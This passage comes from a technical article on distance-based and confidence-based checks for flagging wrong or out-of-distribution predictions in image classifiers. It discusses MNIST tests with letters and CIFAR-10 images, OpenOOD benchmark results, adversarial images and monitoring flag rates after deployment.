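A threshold set on ordinary images guarantees nothing in any of the three cases. The calibration images contain no examples of unknown classes, so they cannot show how many such images the check would accept. Under changed conditions, the error rate among accepted predictions can rise even if the score works as well as before. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of errors and flags 5% of correct predictions. If the network is wrong on 2% of ordinary images, about 0.4% of accepted predictions are wrong. If fog raises the network's error rate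 to 20%, 5% of accepted predictions are wrong at the same threshold. Someone may also choose a deliberately altered image because it passes the check. The risk certificates in *ShiftGuard* do not cover these cases either. Gogulapati ran no tests on shifted data and warns that accuracy can change even on a new test set collected in nominally the same way.

### Letters, digits and photographs given to the MNIST network

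In their 2025 paper, Sikar and colleagues gave their MNIST network three kinds of images it had not been trained on: 550 handwritten digits from another collection, 2,860 handwritten letters from the same collection, and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, all converted to MNIST format. They did not retrain the network. The table shows the share of each set that lies at or beyond a given distance from the predicted class's centroid, and that the check would therefore flag:

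| Threshold | MNIST training images | Other digits | Letters | Converted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 14.5% |
| 0.50 | 1.3% | 6.9% | 17.0% | 47.4% |
| 0.30 | 2.8% | 14.0% | 32.8% | 72.8% |
| 0.10 | 6.1% | 27.6% | 53.0% | 93.1% |
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 61.3% | 97.0% |

As we would hope, the check flags more of a set the less that set resembles MNIST. But the results depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.70, close to the thresholds published in 2024, the network would classify more than 42,000 pictures of animals and vehicles as digits without a flag. Near that distance the softmax confidence is at most about one half, so this threshold flags only pictures that the network does not clearly assign to one digit.

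The other digits belong to known classes but appear under changed conditions. The check flags them four times as often as MNIST digits at 0.05, but the paper does not give the network's accuracy on them, so it is unclear how many of the 177 flags mark actual errors.

Letters are the hardest case. Even at the strictest threshold, the check accepts 1,106 of them, or 38.7%, and all of those predictions are wrong by definition. Some are only formally wrong, because a handwritten O can be identical to a zero. But lookalikes cannot account for all of them. If the collection has 55 pictures of each of the 52 upper- and lower-case letters, counting O, o, I, l, Z, z, S, s, B, b, g and q as lookalikes gives 660 pictures, so at least 446 of the accepted pictures show other letters.

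One lower-case z lies only 0.009 from the centroid of the twos. The median distance of correctly classified twos is larger, so any threshold that accepts half of them also accepts this z. The average z lies 0.210 from the centroid. Sikar and colleagues say they are interested in how reasonable predictions are on average, not in individual cases, but a deployed check has to decide about individual images.

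At a threshold of 0.05, about 0.16% of the accepted MNIST predictions are wrong. If one image in twenty were a letter instead of a digit, that figure would rise to 2.3%, about fifteen times as high.

These tests do not show that distance detects unfamiliar images better than confidence does. In a similar earlier experiment by Hendrycks and Gimpel, on a different MNIST network, softmax confidence separated MNIST digits from black-and-white CIFAR-10 pictures with an AUROC of 0.95, from handwritten characters with 0.96 and from typeface characters with 0.85. The full set of published percentages implies an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.98 for softmax distance on the black-and-white CIFAR-10 pictures. Softmax distance is nearly a rescaled confidence, so, allowing for the different networks, this is roughly what one would expect from confidence alone.

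### Small distances far from the training data

Softmax distance can be small even for an input that is nothing like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of network, built from ReLU units that set negative values to zero, almost always gives high confidence far from its training data. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each.

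If we start from some input and keep moving in one direction, we eventually enter a region that we never leave. From there on, each class score changes at a constant rate, so if one class gains on the others, its lead grows without limit.

With two classes, if the predicted class's logit lead grows by 0.5 with each step, the confidence is 0.73 after two steps and 0.993 after ten. The distance from the predicted class's corner falls from 0.38 to 0.009, so the prediction looks safer as the input moves farther from the training data.

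The class scores are weighted sums of the penultimate features, so one class's lead over the others can grow without limit only if the features do too, which also increases their distance from every centroid. An unfamiliar image can also change the features in directions that don't affect the class scores.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so real images cannot be infinitely far from the training data. The theorem therefore does not imply high confidence for every unfamiliar image, and most of the converted CIFAR-10 images got low confidence. Hein and colleagues also found a training method that lowers confidence far from the training data while keeping the test error about the same. It has to be applied during training, so it cannot be used to add a check to a finished network.

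An unfamiliar image can still have a small feature distance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such a distance measures whether an image's features are atypical, not whether the image comes from outside the training distribution. Only a few feature dimensions help to recognise outside images, and those dimensions usually can't be identified without examples of such images. Training a network only on digits, for instance, does little to make it compute a feature that separates a z from a 2. If the two pictures produce the same features, no distance or threshold can separate them.

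### Benchmarks with unknown classes

How well feature distances work therefore has to be measured. OpenOOD v1.5 compares about 40 methods for detecting unknown classes. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times and tested whether each score could separate CIFAR-10 test images from two groups of other images. The harder group consists of photographs of other objects, from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The easier group consists of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. They ran a similar test with a ResNet-50 trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, where they formed the groups by how hard the detectors found each dataset. The table gives the AUROC for some of the scores:

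| Score | CIFAR-10, harder | CIFAR-10, easier | ImageNet, harder | ImageNet, easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| KL matching | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.766 | 0.876 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |

KL matching, which compares an image's softmax output with class averages, is the method in the benchmark most similar to the softmax-centroid check. It does much worse than confidence on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on ImageNet. Mahalanobis distance to class means does worse than confidence in all four columns and is barely better than chance on the harder ImageNet images. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single centre for all classes together, does better than confidence in all four columns,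 by 0.010 to 0.018. Nearest-neighbour distance does best in three columns but does worse than confidence on the harder ImageNet images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case.

These results are far less favourable to Mahalanobis distance than those of Lee and colleagues, who introduced it for this purpose in 2018. They used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested how well each score flagged photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. Confidence reached an AUROC of 0.899, and Mahalanobis distance on the final features reached 0.939. When they also adjusted each image slightly before measuring its distance and combined distances from several layers, the AUROC rose to 0.991.

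However, Lee and colleagues tuned that version on 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 images from the same unfamiliar dataset they tested on. In deployment, nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar images will arrive. When Lee and colleagues replaced the unfamiliar images with deliberately altered ones for tuning, the AUROC was 0.955, still well above confidence's AUROC. In OpenOOD v1.5, where the unknown classes used for tuning never appear in the test, the several-layer version had an AUROC of only 0.604 on the harder CIFAR-10 group and 0.739 on the easier one. The networks and test images also differ, so tuning may not explain the whole gap.

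Test results also depend on which unknown classes are chosen. CIFAR-100 contains bears and foxes, which resemble the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), which argues for Mahalanobis distances taken from several layers, tests on images of pure noise and on only 50 of the 100 classes, chosen because they have no counterpart in CIFAR-10. Unfamiliar flowers and household items should be easier to detect than foxes, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence that the method can detect lookalikes.

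Showing the network outside images during training fairly reliably improves detection on CIFAR-10. The best such method in OpenOOD v1.5 reached 0.948 on the harder group, compared with 0.880 for plain confidence, but this again requires retraining.

### Unknown images and ordinary errors

A good detector of unknown classes can still be poor at finding misclassifications, and the benchmarks do not reward it for finding them. OpenOOD v1.5 counts every CIFAR-10 test image as normal, whether or not the network classified it correctly. At 95% accuracy, about 440 of the 9,000 normal images are errors, and the benchmark penalizes a detector for ranking them as suspicious.

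The two tasks also require different information. Ordinary errors come mostly from ambiguity between known classes, while detecting unknown classes depends on how novel an image is. Distance to a single centroid measures novelty more directly than ambiguity. This is consistent with the results of Jaeger and colleagues, in which the Mahalanobis score was better than confidence at detecting unknown classes but worse at detecting ordinary errors.

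Other detectors show the same contrast. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) proposed a score that detected unfamiliar images almost perfectly on several datasets. In one experiment it flagged all of the Gaussian noise images, while the Trust Score and softmax confidence flagged none. The three scores were about equally good at detecting ordinary errors. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared confidence scores on a wide range of medical images and found that scores that were better at detecting unfamiliar images were not necessarily better at detecting errors on familiar ones. It recommends testing error detection separately.

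Training that helps a distance score find misclassifications may make it worse at detecting unknown images. Mandelbaum and Weinshall's distance score found errors better after they trained the network to pull the features of each class together. *Don't Collapse Your Features* argues that a loss with a similar aim, which draws features towards their class centres, makes unknown images harder to detect. A plausible reason is that a network trained to ignore differences within a class may also ignore the differences that distinguish unknown images from known ones.

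Fog or blur in images of known classes can move both correct and incorrect predictions away from their centroids, so a large distance can indicate changed conditions without identifying which predictions are wrong. This may partly explain why Mahalanobis distance was worse than confidence at ranking errors on the altered ImageNet photographs of Shin and Kim, and why CANARY, which mostly follows confidence, improved on confidence only slightly.

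Zhang and colleagues also tested whether detectors could accept such images while rejecting unknown classes, and found that every current approach had serious difficulty. Anyone who expects both kinds of image should therefore measure false alarms on correctly classified images from the new conditions as well as on ordinary ones.

### Images altered on purpose

Someone can alter an image so slightly that it looks the same to people but the network misclassifies it. Softmax scores can do worse than chance at flagging these errors. In the 2019 introspection paper, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.144 on one kind of alteration, which means that in about 86% of pairs of an altered and an unaltered image, the altered one got the more trustworthy score. The Trust Score had an AUROC of 0.561. Softmax-centroid distance would very likely fail as softmax confidence did, because a confident output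 lies close to a centroid. On another kind of alteration, applied to CIFAR-10, softmax confidence was the best of the three scores tested, so the result depends heavily on how the image was altered.

Lee and colleagues tested a detector based on Mahalanobis distance on four standard kinds of image alteration. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.916 to 0.999 when they fitted it to the same kind of alteration they tested it on. When they fitted it to only one kind, its AUROC was 0.989, 0.939 and 0.781 on the other three. The detector outperformed two earlier ones in most of the tests. These figures don't apply to a plain centroid check, because the detector combined distances from several layers, using weights learned from altered images.

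More importantly, the alterations were designed to fool only the classifier. Someone who knows about the distance check can look for an image that fools both, and the check cannot catch an image whose features are typical of the wrong class. High scores on fixed sets of altered images are therefore weak evidence of security. If deliberate attacks are a concern, the test has to include people who know how the check works and are trying to get past it.

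### Monitoring after deployment

No threshold can be guaranteed to work on images nobody has seen, so the operator has to monitor the check in use. The flag rate is the easiest quantity to track because it needs no labels. With the MNIST network and a threshold of 0.05, 2,000 ordinary pictures should produce about 165 flags, give or take 12. If one picture in twenty were a letter, the number would rise to about 218, which is hard to miss. With a threshold of 0.70, it would rise from about 2.5 to 5, which could easily be chance. It therefore helps to record the distances and count how many exceed a lower threshold, even if the check flags at a higher one.

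The flag rate should also be tracked for each predicted class. If a form adds a field for letters, the rate might change mainly for predictions of two and five, and the change could be too small to notice in the overall rate. A fall in the rate also needs attention, because a faulty camera may produce images that the network classifies with high confidence.

The flag rate doesn't include errors that lie close to a centroid, because the flag misses them. Reviewers normally see only flagged images, so the operator also needs people to label a random sample of accepted predictions. These people need a "none of these classes" option. Without one, they would have to label a letter given to a digit classifier as one of the ten digits.

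The sample can be small. In ordinary use, 300 accepted MNIST predictions should include about 0.5 errors on average, compared with about 7 if one in twenty incoming pictures were a letter. An alarm set at three or more errors would catch that change about 97% of the time. It would go off by chance in about 1.3% of samples, or roughly twice in three years of weekly sampling.

The binomial bound from the previous section holds even if the images have changed since calibration, because a random sample represents the period it comes from. The bound applies only to that period's error rate, not to the following month's.

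If the flag rate rises but the error rate among accepted images does not, the images may only look different, and a new threshold set on recent labelled images can reduce needless reviews. If that error rate rises, the operator should tighten the threshold or send every image to review until the cause is clear. A new threshold is enough only if the score still ranks the new errors as more suspicious than correct classifications. A letter z at a distance of 0.009 from the centroid of the twos will pass any useful threshold, so if letters keep arriving, the network must be trained to recognise them as separate classes, or another system must filter them out first. A retrained network needs new centroids and thresholds.
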